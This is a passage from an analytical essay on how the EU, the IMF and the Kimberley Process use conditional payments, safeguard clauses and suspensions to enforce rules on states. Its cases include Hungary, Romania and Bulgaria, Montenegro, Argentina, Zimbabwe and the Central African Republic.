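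The freeze may still have deepened it. These causes are hard to weigh against each other because they overlap. Corruption angered voters and was also the legal ground for the suspension. The loss of EU money weakened public investment and the currency, which made inflation harder to bring down. A voter who turned against Fidesz because the local hospital was falling apart might have been reacting to the freeze without knowing it.

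Researchers could separate some of these effects by comparing towns. If the freeze reduced support for Fidesz, that support should have fallen further in towns where EU-funded projects stalled than in similar towns that depended less on them. Prices rose in both, so inflation alone should not explain the difference. Surveys could show whom people blamed. Orbán told Hungarians that Brussels was punishing them over migration and the war, and if most of them believed him, the freeze would have helped him. Researchers could also tell a random half of respondents how much money was frozen and why, then compare how the two halves intended to vote. To estimate the economic damage, economists could compare Hungary with a weighted mix of neighbouring countries whose combined economic path had matched Hungary's before 2022.

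The evidence that the money influenced the new governments' behaviour is stronger. Magyar's government had passed few of the necessary laws when human rights groups reviewed its record in June 2026, but by the end of September it had met nearly every recovery milestone. Magyar had promised many of these reforms anyway, so the money probably affected their timing more than whether they happened.

The child protection law is a harder test of the EU's leverage, because repealing it would hurt Magyar politically. The law was one of the Commission's original reasons for blocking cohesion funds, and von der Leyen said in May that Hungary had more to do on it. In April The Citizen's *‘Landmark’ EU court ruling rejects Hungary anti-LGBTQ law* described Magyar as "desperate" to unblock the money, but his government had not repealed the law by early September. If the government repeals it only when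 the last of the money depends on repeal, that will be better evidence of the EU's leverage than the 126 milestones.

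## Monitoring and safeguard clauses after entry to the European Union

Any member can veto a stronger version of Article 7, because changing the EU's treaties requires every government's consent. A candidate has no such veto and must accept the terms of its accession treaty or stay outside. Existing members can therefore use their leverage before a country joins to make it agree to penalties they can impose afterwards. They did this cautiously in earlier enlargements and are now drafting a much stronger version for Montenegro.

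### The old safeguard clauses

The accession treaties of 2003, 2005 and 2011 contained safeguard clauses, which let the EU take corrective measures if a new member broke promises it had made in the negotiations. One clause covered the single market and another cooperation between courts and police. According to Subotić's *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026), their main strength was that the Commission could use them without a vote in the Council, so a friendly government could not block them. But the treaties did not spell out the penalties, and the Commission could invoke the clauses only until three years after entry, which for Hungary and Poland was 2007.

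The Commission invoked the clauses twice. In December 2006, days before Bulgaria joined, it used the single-market clause against Bulgarian airlines because the country's safety checks were inadequate. The airlines had to keep operating in the EU as foreign carriers until September 2008, when the Commission lifted the restriction after inspections found a clear improvement.

The second, more political case began three days before Croatia joined in 2013, when it changed its law on the European arrest warrant so that it would not have to hand over suspects for crimes committed before 7 August 2002. This protected, among others, Josip Perković, a former Yugoslav intelligence officer wanted in Germany over the murder of a Croatian émigré. That September the Commission moved under the clause on courts and police to freeze €120 million meant to prepare Croatia for Schengen. A week later Croatia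 agreed to change the law back by 1 January 2014, and it extradited Perković that month.

Subotić takes both cases as evidence that safeguard clauses can bring quick compliance. They can, at least when a government has as little at stake as Romania's did in 2012 and the penalty is almost certain.

### Reports on Romania and Bulgaria

Romania and Bulgaria joined on 1 January 2007 with their courts only partly reformed and corruption widespread. The treaty allowed the other members to postpone entry by a year, but they kept to the date. Instead, the Commission set up the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM), which gave Romania four benchmarks and Bulgaria six, on the courts, corruption and, in Bulgaria, organised crime. The Commission reported on their progress every six months at first and later about once a year.

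The Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM) was based on the safeguard clauses, so it initially carried a penalty. If a country failed its benchmarks, other members could stop recognising its court judgments and arrest warrants. The Commission never used this power over the benchmarks, and its time limit for doing so expired at the end of 2009. The penalty was also odd, because refusing a Romanian arrest warrant would have helped any corrupt official who had fled abroad. The CVM reports continued for more than a decade with no sanction of their own.

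Withholding money had more effect. In July 2008 the Commission used its ordinary powers over EU spending to freeze several hundred million euros of aid to Bulgaria over fraud and mismanagement, and by November Bulgaria had permanently lost about €220 million. Marović and Barbullushi (2026), in *Enforcement, Incentives, and the Missing Link*, count this as one of the few times the CVM had real leverage, because its reports then came with a material loss. The government lost the 2009 election to a party that had campaigned against corruption, though by then the financial crisis had also reached Bulgaria.

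Some Commission reports did bring results. Romania had set up an agency to check politicians' wealth, as its benchmarks required, but in 2010 the constitutional court struck down the agency's main powers and parliament passed a weak replacement law. In its report that July, the Commission severely criticised the new law, and parliament strengthened it within weeks. Romania was hoping to enter Schengen the following spring, so the criticism may not have been the only pressure. Romanian prosecutors also won convictions against a series of senior politicians, including a former prime minister, Adrian Năstase.

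The Commission had less success when the governing party's leaders felt threatened by the reforms. In January 2017 it told Romania that it could close the CVM once the country had carried out 12 recommendations. The Social Democrats, who had just taken office, rewrote the laws on judges and prosecutors, and in 2018 the justice minister forced out the chief anti-corruption prosecutor, Laura Codruța Kövesi. In November 2018 the Commission reported that Romania was undoing earlier progress and added eight recommendations, but the government largely ignored them. It changed its approach only after the party lost heavily in the European elections of May 2019. The party's leader, Liviu Dragnea, went to prison for corruption the day after the vote. A later government replaced the laws in 2022.

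Bulgaria satisfied the Commission sooner, as the Commission reported in October 2019. The following summer, Bulgarians protested for months against corruption in the government and the prosecution service. Marović and Barbullushi conclude that Bulgaria had met its benchmarks on paper without dealing with high-level corruption. They see this as a general weakness of narrow benchmarks, under which governments are rewarded for formal compliance. The Commission formally closed both cases in September 2023.

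The reports probably also lost force through repetition. A government that had received ten critical reports and lost nothing had little reason to fear another. A good report brought no fixed reward either. The other members decided whether to offer one, and for several years the reward they had in mind was entry to the Schengen area.

### Schengen as a second gate

A new EU member can enter Schengen only if every country already inside agrees. In December 2010 France and Germany publicly asked the EU to postpone Romania's and Bulgaria's entry until both had made progress on corruption and the courts. The Commission insisted that Schengen had no formal connection with the CVM. But Milada Anna Vachudova and Aneta Spendzharova, two political scientists whom Subotić cites, found that linking the two significantly increased both governments' incentive to reform. The link was part of the pressure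 on Victor Ponta in 2012.

Meeting the Commission's benchmarks did not guarantee Romania and Bulgaria entry to Schengen, because each government could set its own conditions for admitting them. In November 2022 the Commission announced that Romania had met all its benchmarks, but two weeks later Austria vetoed both countries' entry, mainly because of irregular migration. The Netherlands, which had long objected over the rule of law, was by then ready to admit Romania but not Bulgaria. Croatia, which had joined the EU six years after Romania and Bulgaria, entered Schengen in January 2023. Checks at their borders with the rest of Schengen ended at airports and seaports in March 2024 and on land in January 2025.

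Schengen thus gave the other members leverage over Romania, but Romania had little assurance that it would get the benefit, and keep it, if it complied. The other members could also use this leverage only once, since they could not withhold entry from a country that had already joined.

### The designs of 2026

In June 2026 Germany, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg circulated an informal paper on future accession treaties. According to European Western Balkans' *EU members propose improved accession treaties to uphold support for enlargement* (2026), they wanted a safeguard clause that lasts longer than three years and covers the rule of law, democratic principles and media freedom. They also wanted new members to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office. According to Alfapress' *EU prepares for enlargement, analysis by REL*, they asked only for a "detailed discussion"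 of temporary limits on new members' votes where decisions need unanimity, such as foreign policy, the long-term budget and further enlargement. Such limits would, in effect, delay a new member's veto until some years after it joined.

The delayed veto was first proposed in the Staged Accession Model, which Subotić and other researchers in Belgrade and Brussels published in 2021. Under the model, candidates receive some benefits of membership before they join, as they complete reforms, and the rest later. Marović and Barbullushi also want to open benefits in stages and withdraw them if a country backslides, but they reject any limit on the veto. They propose that a qualified majority trigger the safeguards, using objective criteria, and that the penalties restrict funding and access. The EU's Growth Plan for the Western Balkans already pays for reforms in this way before entry, but it ends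 in 2027.

EUalive's *EU prepares strict new safeguards for future members as Montenegro nears accession* describes the draft legal texts that the Commission produced in October. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, then proposed a compromise, which Oslobođenje's *EU uvodi strožije mehanizme zaštite, Crna Gora prva će ih osjetiti* (2026) reports. The table compares the drafts and the compromise with the earlier clauses.

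| | Clauses of 2003–2011 | Commission draft, October 2026 | Irish compromise, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period after entry | 3 years | Up to 15 years | 10 years, plus 5 if a qualified majority agrees |
| Heaviest penalty | Not specified | Loss of the vote in the Council | Loss of the vote in the Council |
| Who decides on that penalty | The Commission (penalty not specified) | The Commission, unless a qualified majority rejects or amends its proposal | 20 of the other 27 members |

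Governments disagree mostly about the last row. France and the Netherlands want a low threshold, while a group led by Italy wants unanimity. Ireland's figure is close to the share of members that Article 7 requires for its final step, but there would be no earlier step at which one leader could block everything. Acting on less serious breaches would require only an ordinary qualified majority. A newcomer that lost its vote could no longer do what Hungary did and trade its veto for money.

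Hungary and Poland, which both joined in May 2004, show roughly how the time limits would have worked. A ten-year clause would have covered Orbán's first four years back in office, when he passed the new constitution and the media law. In Poland it would have expired 18 months before PiS came to power. The possible extension would hardly have helped, because the members would have had to vote for it between 2012 and 2014, while Donald Tusk was prime minister and Poland was in good standing. A fixed term of 15 years would have covered the first three and a half years of PiS rule.

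The voting rule has a similar weakness. The Council never found 21 governments willing to declare a clear risk in Hungary, and finding 20 is not much easier. Under the Commission's version, a government that did not want to take sides could have stayed silent without blocking a penalty, which would have stood even if 14 governments had opposed it. But the Commission would still have had to be willing to propose the penalty, and it never proposed Article 7 against Hungary.

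The draft also covers the time between signing the treaty and joining. The Commission would monitor the country and could recommend delaying its entry, and under the Irish text the members could postpone it a year at a time. Croatia's treaty had a milder version, and Marović and Barbullushi credit it with late reforms of the courts and anti-corruption bodies. Several governments, including Germany's and the Netherlands', studied the Commission's reports before ratifying that treaty. Delaying entry is probably the easiest penalty to carry out, because the members would only have to leave things as they are for another year.

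The Irish text keeps the unanimous vote on Schengen and adds explicit conditions on corruption and the courts. Montenegro would have a clearer idea of the conditions than Romania did, but a single government could still block its entry to Schengen after it had met them.

By 12 October 2026 Montenegro had opened all 33 chapters of its accession talks and provisionally closed 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Montenegro* (2026). The member states began drafting its accession treaty in the spring, and their ambassadors are due to discuss the Irish proposal on 11 December. Montenegro cannot negotiate the safeguards. It hopes to finish the talks this year and join by the end of 2028, according to the Polish think tank OSW, but every member state must ratify the treaty before it can join.

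### Second-class membership and a smaller prize

Many researchers in the region object that a country on probation would be a second-class member. In European Western Balkans' *BiEPAG reacts* (2025), a group of Balkan policy experts called membership without voting rights "misguided and misleading". Montenegro's government is less hostile, though it has good reason not to criticize terms it cannot change. In *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria, Montenegro's ambassador says* (Bertuzzi, 2026), its ambassador to the EU accepts safeguards that rest on objective criteria and do not create a second tier of members.

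Marta Kos, the EU's enlargement commissioner, replies that new members which respect the rules "will not even notice those safeguards" (European Western Balkans, *Safeguards against backsliding*, 2026). Her answer holds for penalties that follow a breach, but not for an automatic delay in granting veto rights, which even a law-abiding newcomer would notice at the first unanimous vote. The drafts reportedly contain only the penalty for breaches.

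There is still some inequality, because an older member could commit the same breach and keep its vote unless every other leader agreed to act. Subotić points out that EU law already allows temporary differences between members. After 2004, for instance, older members could restrict workers from the new ones for up to seven years. That precedent supports the principle of temporary differences, but those restrictions did not affect a government's vote.

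The other objection is that a less attractive membership will persuade fewer governments to reform. *Challenge accepted* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, acknowledges the need for strong safeguards on the rule of law, but expresses doubt that longer transition periods, limits on voting and delayed access to EU money would make membership more attractive or work.

The five governments reply that voters at home will not support enlargement without guarantees, and they have some evidence. Subotić cites a 2025 survey in which opponents of enlargement outnumbered supporters in Germany, France, Austria, Czechia and Belgium. France can ratify an accession only by referendum or with three fifths of parliament. In the model, a membership worth 8 a year with a 90 per cent chance of getting in is a better offer than one worth 10 with a 50 per cent chance.

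The objection is also weaker against penalties than against waiting periods. A penalty for breaking the rules mainly deters governments that do not intend to keep them, while a longer wait for votes or money makes membership less valuable to all candidates. Penalties would also deter honest candidates if they expected a neighbour to abuse the penalties. Montenegro, for example, has unresolved disputes with Croatia. The Commission has suggested that members promise not to veto enlargement decisions solely over such disputes, but only in a declaration attached to the treaty.

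Montenegro's acceptance of the terms is weak evidence of how they will affect other candidates. Montenegro has already made many of the required reforms and is close to joining, so it would lose a great deal by refusing. Candidates with years of difficult reform ahead have more reason to question whether a less valuable membership is worth the effort.

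## IMF loans paid in instalments

Almost every country belongs to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that are short of foreign currency. The Fund gets most of its leverage when a member needs a loan, long after the country joined. It pays most loans in instalments, called tranches, and releases each one only after reviewing what the borrower has done, much as the EU tied payments from its recovery fund to milestones.

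The Fund's Executive Board, whose 25 directors represent the member states, must approve each further payment to a borrower, and no borrower can force it to pay.

### From request to payment

A government that wants a loan negotiates a programme with IMF staff and describes it in a letter of intent. The Fund's guide *IMF Conditionality* distinguishes several kinds of commitment.

| Commitment | What it involves | If the borrower misses it |
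|---|---|---|
| Prior action | A step the government takes before the Board approves the loan or completes a review | The decision waits |
| Quantitative performance criterion | A measurable target, such as a minimum level of reserves | The Board must grant a waiver before paying |
| Indicative target | A more flexible number for tracking progress | No waiver needed, but the Board takes it into account |
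| Structural benchmark | A reform that is often hard to measure, such as restructuring the banks | No waiver needed, but the Board takes it into account |

The staff check the results at each review. If they are satisfied, they announce a staff-level agreement with the government, but the Fund pays nothing until the Board has completed the review. The Board can waive a missed performance criterion if it believes the programme will still succeed, for instance because the miss was small or the government is correcting it. If the staff and the government cannot agree, the review does not reach the Board, payments stop and the programme goes "off track", either for a few months or permanently.

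The IMF says its 2002 guidelines allow conditions on outcomes as well as on specific actions. Outcomes are harder to fake than actions. Bulgaria could meet its EU benchmarks on paper while corruption continued, but a central bank can't meet a target for dollar reserves without holding the dollars. But a government can do what it promised and still miss an outcome through bad luck, so the Board needs some power to waive the condition.

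### Argentina's loan, 2025–26

On 11 April 2025 the IMF approved a four-year, $20 billion loan to Argentina and paid $12 billion immediately. One performance criterion set a minimum for net international reserves, which are roughly the central bank's foreign currency minus what it will soon have to pay out.

| Date | Stage | Reserves target | Payment | Share of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2025 | Approval | None yet due | $12 billion | 60% |
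| 31 July 2025 | First review | Missed | $2 billion | 10% |
| 21 May 2026 | Second review | Missed | $1 billion | 5% |
| Mid-December 2026 (expected) | Third review | Reports conflict | $0.9 billion | About 4% |

The first three payments total slightly less than the $15.8 billion the Fund reports having paid by May 2026. The Fund lends in its own unit of account, whose dollar value changes.

Argentina missed its first reserves target in mid-June 2025. The IMF's Board completed the review anyway, citing corrective measures, and the Fund then lowered the target, according to LatinNews' *Economic Highlights* (2025). Before the midterm elections that October, many Argentines moved their savings into dollars, and the country missed its end-of-year target too.

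The second review took until May 2026. According to the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation*, the government asked for a waiver and for new June targets that allowed for the shortfall. Its case was reasonable, because it had met its budget targets and most of its structural benchmarks, and since January the central bank had bought about $7.5 billion under a new programme of daily purchases. The Board agreed and released the money.

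Before the third review, the Fund lowered another target, the budget surplus before interest payments, from 2.2 to 1.4 per cent of output, according to Morales's *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target* (2026). In October the staff announced another agreement. Arbia's *Cómo seguirá el acuerdo con el FMI luego de la aprobación* (2026) reported that Argentina had met its budget and reserves targets, while El Ágora Digital's *El FMI aprobó la revisión técnica, pero patea el próximo desembolso* (2026) reported that the staff had approved the review despite missed targets. Both could be right if they were referring to different targets. The Board will take up the review in mid-December, according to La Capital's *El FMI se reunirá a mediados de diciembre para habilitar el desembolso* (2026).

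Argentina therefore missed its reserves target twice and received its money both times. The Fund did get something by waiting, since the central bank started buying dollars before the second review was complete. But the purchases also started after the election, and buying dollars tends to weaken the peso, which a government facing voters has good reason to avoid. In the earlier model's terms, *c* had probably fallen by January, so withholding the tranche may only partly explain the purchases.

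### What early payment gives away

Suppose a lender offers 20 over a programme with nine reviews, and meeting the conditions for each review costs the government the equivalent of 1.5. If the lender pays 2 at approval and 2 after each review, the government gains 0.5 every time it complies, so it continues to the end. If the lender pays 12 at approval, less than 0.9 is left for each review, so the government does better to stop complying at once and keep 60 per cent of the money.

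The example treats the loan as a gift, but a government has to repay it. Each tranche is therefore worth less to the government than its face value, which makes the problem worse. But failing a review can also frighten private investors and other lenders, and this may cost the government more than losing the tranche. Argentina is trying to borrow from the markets again, so it has much more at stake in December than $900 million.

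The Fund has good reason to pay early when investors are about to pull their money out of a country, because a small first payment may not stop them and the whole programme may fail. *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (Montiel, Cohen-Setton and Li, 2024), a study for the Fund's own evaluation office, identified six programmes of this kind, including Hungary's and Latvia's in 2008, in which the Fund paid most of the money early. About 60 per cent of them reached completion, compared with 45 per cent of all the large loans in the study, even though early payment left the Fund with less money to withhold. Six programmes are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that a country which recovers its investors' confidence may also find the conditions easier to meet.

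The Fund can hold back more of a loan when the danger is less immediate. Sri Lanka received about a ninth of its $3 billion loan at approval in 2023. It received another $700 million in May 2026, after its fifth and sixth reviews, according to Daily FT's *IMF unlocks $ 700 m, says fiscal response to shocks appropriate* (2026). Egypt received $2 billion of its $8 billion loan after its own fifth and sixth reviews, in a programme that ends this month, according to EnterpriseAM's *IMF completes fifth, sixth reviews of Egypt’s USD 8 bn loan program*.

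The lender's leverage depends on the timing of the reforms as well as the timing of the payments. Montiel and colleagues found that borrowers generally planned to make most of their budget cuts and tax rises late in the programme. If the lender pays early, it has little left to withhold when those cuts and tax rises are due.

In September 2026 the IMF's Board finished reviewing programmes from 2018 to 2024, and most directors supported earlier adjustment where it was necessary and feasible, according to Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable*. In Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026), the charity's Nabil Abdo called this "failed shock therapy" that leaves ordinary people to bear large cuts made all at once. Earlier cuts would give the Fund more leverage, but they could also turn voters against the programme before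 it has achieved anything. A government that fears losing office may then abandon it.

### How often programmes break down

In 1999 Michael Mussa and Miguel Savastano, two IMF economists, published a study comparing what the Fund had promised with what it had paid under roughly 600 arrangements approved between 1973 and 1997. The Fund had paid less than half of the promised money in more than a third of the arrangements, and at least three quarters of it in fewer than half. Some of the borrowers that received less had recovered early and no longer needed the money, so the figures overstate how often programmes failed.

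A 2005 IMF review found fewer permanent interruptions but no decline in temporary ones or in the average delay. The IMF's *2018 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2019) finds that a larger share of the 133 programmes running between September 2011 and the end of 2017 went off track than in the previous decade.

Montiel and colleagues compared 38 loans above the Fund's normal limits with 73 ordinary ones, all approved between 2002 and July 2023.

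| Result | Loans above the normal limits | Ordinary loans |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 45% | 42% |
| Largely carried out | 11% | 11% |
| Off track | 45% | 47% |

Borrowers in both groups were recorded as meeting about 90 per cent of their performance criteria, even though almost half the programmes broke down, because the Fund's database counts only completed reviews. A borrower that meets nine out of ten criteria at its first review, then fails all of them and never completes the second, will still score 90 per cent.

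The breakdowns show that the Fund does stop paying. In the model's terms, *q* is far higher for an IMF borrower than it was for Hungary under Article 7. But a threat that worked perfectly would never have to be carried out, so the breakdowns also show that many governments either decided the tranche was not worth the conditions or could not meet them. Both reviews give some support to the second explanation, because they found that programmes often relied on overly optimistic growth forecasts. A government can therefore miss a target because its economy grew more slowly than the Fund expected, without having refused to comply.

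### Shorter suspensions for American allies

Randall Stone, a political scientist, studied whether the Fund punishes all borrowers alike by measuring how long programmes stayed suspended after borrowers broke their conditions. In *Lending Credibility* (2002), he used monthly data on 26 post-communist countries in the 1990s and found that suspensions were shorter for those that received more American aid. In a 2004 article, he used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 and found that suspensions were shorter for those with close ties to the United States, France or Britain.

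Russia was the most prominent case in the first study. In March 1996 the IMF approved a loan of about $10 billion, three months before a presidential election that the American government badly wanted Boris Yeltsin to win.

A short suspension is a weak penalty because, at the discount factor used earlier, a tranche that arrives three months late loses less than 3 per cent of its value. Stone argues that favoured borrowers understood this and broke their loan conditions more often.

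The correlation could also arise without any pressure from Washington, because the United States gives aid to countries whose collapse would harm their neighbours, and the Fund might treat those countries gently of its own accord. Still, *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a later policy brief from Boston University, concludes that countries aligned with the Fund's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with less stringent conditions. These countries may therefore get both easier conditions and shorter penalties for breaking them.

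### Large debtors and other lenders

Argentina owes the Fund well over $50 billion, more than any other country. It received about $44 billion under a programme that began in 2018 and broke down the next year, and the Fund lent it roughly the same amount again from 2022, mainly to repay the first loan. Withholding a tranche now would make Argentina more likely to default on its debt to the Fund, a risk that worries the Fund much less when the debtor is small. The directors are aware of this, and in May 2026 they urged Argentina to reduce the Fund's exposure gradually.

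Borrowers can also look for money elsewhere. In October 2025, shortly before Argentina's midterm elections, the US Treasury gave the country access to $20 billion through a currency swap, an exchange of dollars for pesos that the two sides later reverse. Argentina drew only part of the money and soon repaid what it had drawn. But the offer came while the country was falling behind on its reserves target, and it made the Fund's next $1 billion look less important.

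Angola borrowed $2 billion from China's Export-Import Bank in 2004, when its talks with the Fund had stalled, partly over how openly the government accounted for its oil money. Angola could do without the Fund only while oil prices were high. It borrowed from the Fund in 2009, after prices fell, and again from 2018. The Fund's leverage over an oil exporter therefore depends heavily on the oil price.

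### After the last tranche

Once the Fund has paid the last instalment, it has nothing left to withhold. Its staff still visit countries that owe it large sums, but a poor assessment carries no penalty. In September 2026 the IMF reported after such a visit that reform had slowed in Angola, whose last programme ended in 2021. The staff attributed the slowdown to favourable external conditions rather than to the end of the payments. Both explanations could be true, since a government with plenty of oil revenue and no review ahead has little reason to reform quickly.

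Pakistan reversed course more sharply. It completed a three-year programme in September 2016, let its budget and trade deficits widen before the 2018 election, and was borrowing from the Fund again by 2019. The election may explain the spending, but the Fund could no longer do much to stop it once the programme had ended.

The prospect of another loan gives a government some reason to keep to the Fund's terms after the last payment. But a government that expects another rescue may also worry less about the next crisis. Of the 52 programmes on ordinary lending terms in the IMF's 2018 review, 39 had ended. Seven of those led to a new loan that the country drew within two years, and 12 led to arrangements meant mostly to reassure investors. Repeat borrowing was much more common among the poorest members. About two thirds of them had at least one programme between 2010 and 2017, and around half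 of those had one in at least six of the eight years. The Fund rarely loses its leverage over such countries for long, but if they need its help that often, the earlier programmes probably did not solve their problems.

### The dispute over ownership

IMF staff use the word "ownership" for a government's own commitment to the reforms in its programme. Critics argue that governments do as little as possible to carry out reforms they do not want and drop them later, while governments that do want the reforms need no conditions. Argentina's record partly supports this argument. President Javier Milei had campaigned on ending the budget deficit, and in 2025 his government met its budget targets but missed its reserves target, which it was much less enthusiastic about.

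Defenders of conditions reply that governments are rarely united. The political scientist James Vreeland argued that leaders sometimes seek an IMF programme to overcome opponents at home. His main example was Uruguay, whose president turned to the Fund in 1990 although the country had ample reserves. On this view, conditions can help a government that wants reform but cannot get it through parliament on its own.

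The Fund has moved some way towards its critics' position. It used to set structural performance criteria, under which a government that failed to pass a particular reform needed a formal waiver. The Fund has since abolished these criteria, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018). Structural reforms are now mostly benchmarks, which a borrower can miss without a waiver.

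The Fund has no good measure of ownership, so it is hard to tell whether ownership makes programmes succeed. The 2018 review attributes the fall in completion rates to weaker ownership, but it also uses completion as its indicator of ownership, so the argument is circular. A better test would measure a government's commitment before the first payment, for example from its election promises, and compare how often committed and reluctant governments finished their programmes.

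### Penalties against members

The Fund can also penalise a state as a member, although it has seldom done so. Its founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, allows three steps against a state that breaks its obligations. The Fund can first declare the state ineligible to borrow. If the breach continues, it can suspend the state's voting rights, which requires 70 per cent of the total voting power. The last step is compulsory withdrawal, which requires a majority of member states that together hold 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has more than 15 per cent, so it can block any expulsion.

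These penalties mainly apply to members that have not paid their debts or refuse to provide information, because missing a loan condition is not a breach of the Articles.

Czechoslovakia, a founding member, changed the value of its currency in 1953 without consulting the Fund and would not supply the economic data it owed. The Fund declared it ineligible to borrow that year and ended its membership at the end of 1954. As a member of the Soviet bloc, Czechoslovakia had little prospect of borrowing from the Fund, and it made no concessions. It rejoined in 1990, after communist rule collapsed.

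Zimbabwe fell behind on its repayments to the IMF in early 2001, and the Fund declared it ineligible to borrow that September. The Fund suspended its voting rights in June 2003 and began the procedure to expel it that December. In August 2005, shortly before the Board was due to consider expulsion, Zimbabwe paid $120 million. By February 2006 it had cleared its arrears to the Fund's main account, and the expulsion procedure ended.

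The threat had made Zimbabwe pay, but the country's economic policy kept getting worse. The central bank's governor, Gideon Gono, admitted that the bank had printed 21 trillion Zimbabwean dollars to buy foreign currency to pay the Fund. Hyperinflation followed, though the payments were only a small part of the cause. Zimbabwe regained its vote in 2010 and paid off its remaining arrears to the Fund in 2016, but it did not get a new loan, because it still owed money to the World Bank and other lenders.

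## Kimberley Process suspensions and the consensus rule

The Kimberley Process (KP), which regulates the trade in rough diamonds, can close a country's legal export market, but normally only if no participant objects. The IMF, by contrast, can stop a payment without the borrower's agreement. The KP has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the EU counts as one participant.

The KP grew out of the wars of the 1990s in Angola, Sierra Leone, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups sold diamonds to pay for the fighting. These stones made up as much as 15 per cent of world output at the time, according to *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015) by the KP Civil Society Coalition, a group of NGOs that attends KP meetings as an observer. Producing countries and diamond companies feared a consumer boycott, so they met campaigners in Kimberley, South Africa,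 in May 2000. The certification scheme started in January 2003.

### Certificates, reviews and decisions

Before a parcel of rough diamonds leaves a country, officials seal it in a tamper-resistant container and issue a numbered certificate stating that the stones are conflict-free. Officials in the importing country check the contents against the certificate and can confiscate a parcel that lacks one. The *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008) also includes a rule against trading rough diamonds with non-participants. Nearly every country that mines, cuts or trades diamonds takes part, so a country that loses its place has almost nowhere to sell legally. The scheme is not a treaty, and each participant applies the rules through its own laws. The rules cover only rough stones, so cut and polished diamonds need no certificate.

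Participants check one another's compliance. Each submits an annual report and trade figures, which the others compare. If one country reports shipping 100,000 carats to another, the other's import figures should match. About every three years, a team from three governments, the industry and civil society visits each participant. If there are credible signs of serious violations in a country, the KP can also send a review mission, but only with that country's consent.

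The scheme covers only conflict diamonds, which it defines as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. The definition does not apply if a government's own soldiers kill miners and sell the stones.

Participants decide by consensus, and if they cannot agree, the chair holds consultations. Unlike Article 7 of the EU treaty, the KP's founding text does not exclude the accused state from the decision. It also has no expulsion procedure. The coalition notes that participants have never defined "serious non-compliance", though they agreed on a suspension mechanism in 2007.

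| Country | Problem | KP response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republic of Congo | Exported far more diamonds than it mined | Removed in July 2004 | Tightened its controls and returned in November 2007 |
| Venezuela | Smuggling and missing reports | Agreed to stop trading in 2008 | Still reported no exports in 2014, while smuggling continued |
| Zimbabwe | Killings by state forces in the Marange fields | Supervised exports until 2011 | Exports resumed without a suspension |
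| Central African Republic | Rebels took diamond areas and then the capital | Suspended in May 2013, partly reopened from 2016 | Ban fully lifted in November 2024 |
| Russia | Diamond income during its war in Ukraine | None | Still trades with KP certificates, but faces import bans by the G7 and the EU |

### Early cases, 2004 to 2011

The Republic of Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, joined the Kimberley Process in 2003 because its regulations met the requirements on paper. It was exporting about 5 million carats a year, but the Canadian Mining Journal's *Republic of Congo Dropped from ‘Clean’ Diamond List* reported that a review mission in mid-2004 saw no evidence of diamond production. Canada, which held the chair, removed the country on 9 July, according to Global Witness' *Kimberley Process gets some teeth*. It did so by issuing a new list of participants,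 and the European Commission then deleted the country from the list in EU law.

The Congolese government demanded reinstatement, but the other participants refused. For a while, the country could still export rough diamonds to Lebanon, which was also outside the scheme. Global Witness (2005) found that Lebanon had imported $156 million of them from the Republic of Congo. This was legal because the rules do not cover trade between two outsiders, but Lebanon rejoined later that year, which ended the legal trade. *Blood Diamonds No Longer Congo-Brazzaville's Best Friend* (Deibert, 2007) reports that when the Republic of Congo returned in 2007, the KP's chair credited it with a "very serious domestic effort to put their house in order".

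This is the scheme's clearest success. The country mined few diamonds, so its diamond trade mostly gave other countries' stones a legal origin, and removal from the scheme ended its ability to do this. The government also controlled the office that issued the certificates, so it was able to fix the problem.

Brazil and Ghana avoided removal by cooperating. Brazil stopped exporting diamonds for six months in 2006 after campaigners exposed fraud. Smugglers were using Ghana to sell diamonds from rebel-held parts of Côte d'Ivoire, so Ghana let an independent expert examine every shipment. Venezuela did much less, but the participants never reached a consensus to remove it. It promised in 2008 to stop trading until its controls worked, and six years later it was still reporting no exports, although most of its diamonds were probably crossing into Guyana and Brazil.

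Prospectors found a large diamond deposit at Marange, Zimbabwe, in 2006, and in 2008 state forces seized the area, killing at least 200 diggers. The stones fell outside the KP's definition of conflict diamonds because the killers worked for the government. A review mission in 2009 still recommended suspending Zimbabwe for at least six months. The plenary, the yearly meeting of all participants, instead agreed on a plan under which KP monitors had to approve exports from Marange.

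In June 2010 participants could not agree on whether to approve the export of millions of carats of diamonds from Marange, and Zimbabwe threatened to sell them anyway (AGNEWS, *Zimbabwe Diamonds Fail to Get Conflict-Free Approval*, 2010). In March 2011 the chair, Mathieu Yamba of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, announced that exports could resume at once. The United States objected and threatened action against any buyer, because Zimbabwe's state mining company was under American sanctions (Rukuni, *Zimbabwe diamonds saga takes another twist*, 2011). The plenary ended the restrictions in November 2011. Global Witness, whose 1998 report on Angola had helped start the campaign against conflict diamonds, left the Kimberley Process in December.

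The other participants had some leverage over Zimbabwe, which accepted monitors and a local group reporting on human rights in order to get certificates. But Zimbabwe also had leverage, because uncertified sales on that scale would have weakened the system for everyone, which gave the others good reason to settle.

### The Central African Republic, 2013 to 2024

Rebels had held diamond areas in the east of the Central African Republic since 2010. In March 2013 the Seleka, a coalition of mainly Muslim rebel groups, overthrew the government, and in May the KP suspended the country, the first time it had used its suspension mechanism. The country was poor, and diamonds brought in 40 to 54 per cent of its export earnings, depending on the estimate. The suspension cost the other participants almost nothing. The country had been exporting 350,000 to 420,000 carats a year (Verbruggen 2022, *Illicit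 diamond flows CAR*), or about 0.3 per cent of world production in 2013.

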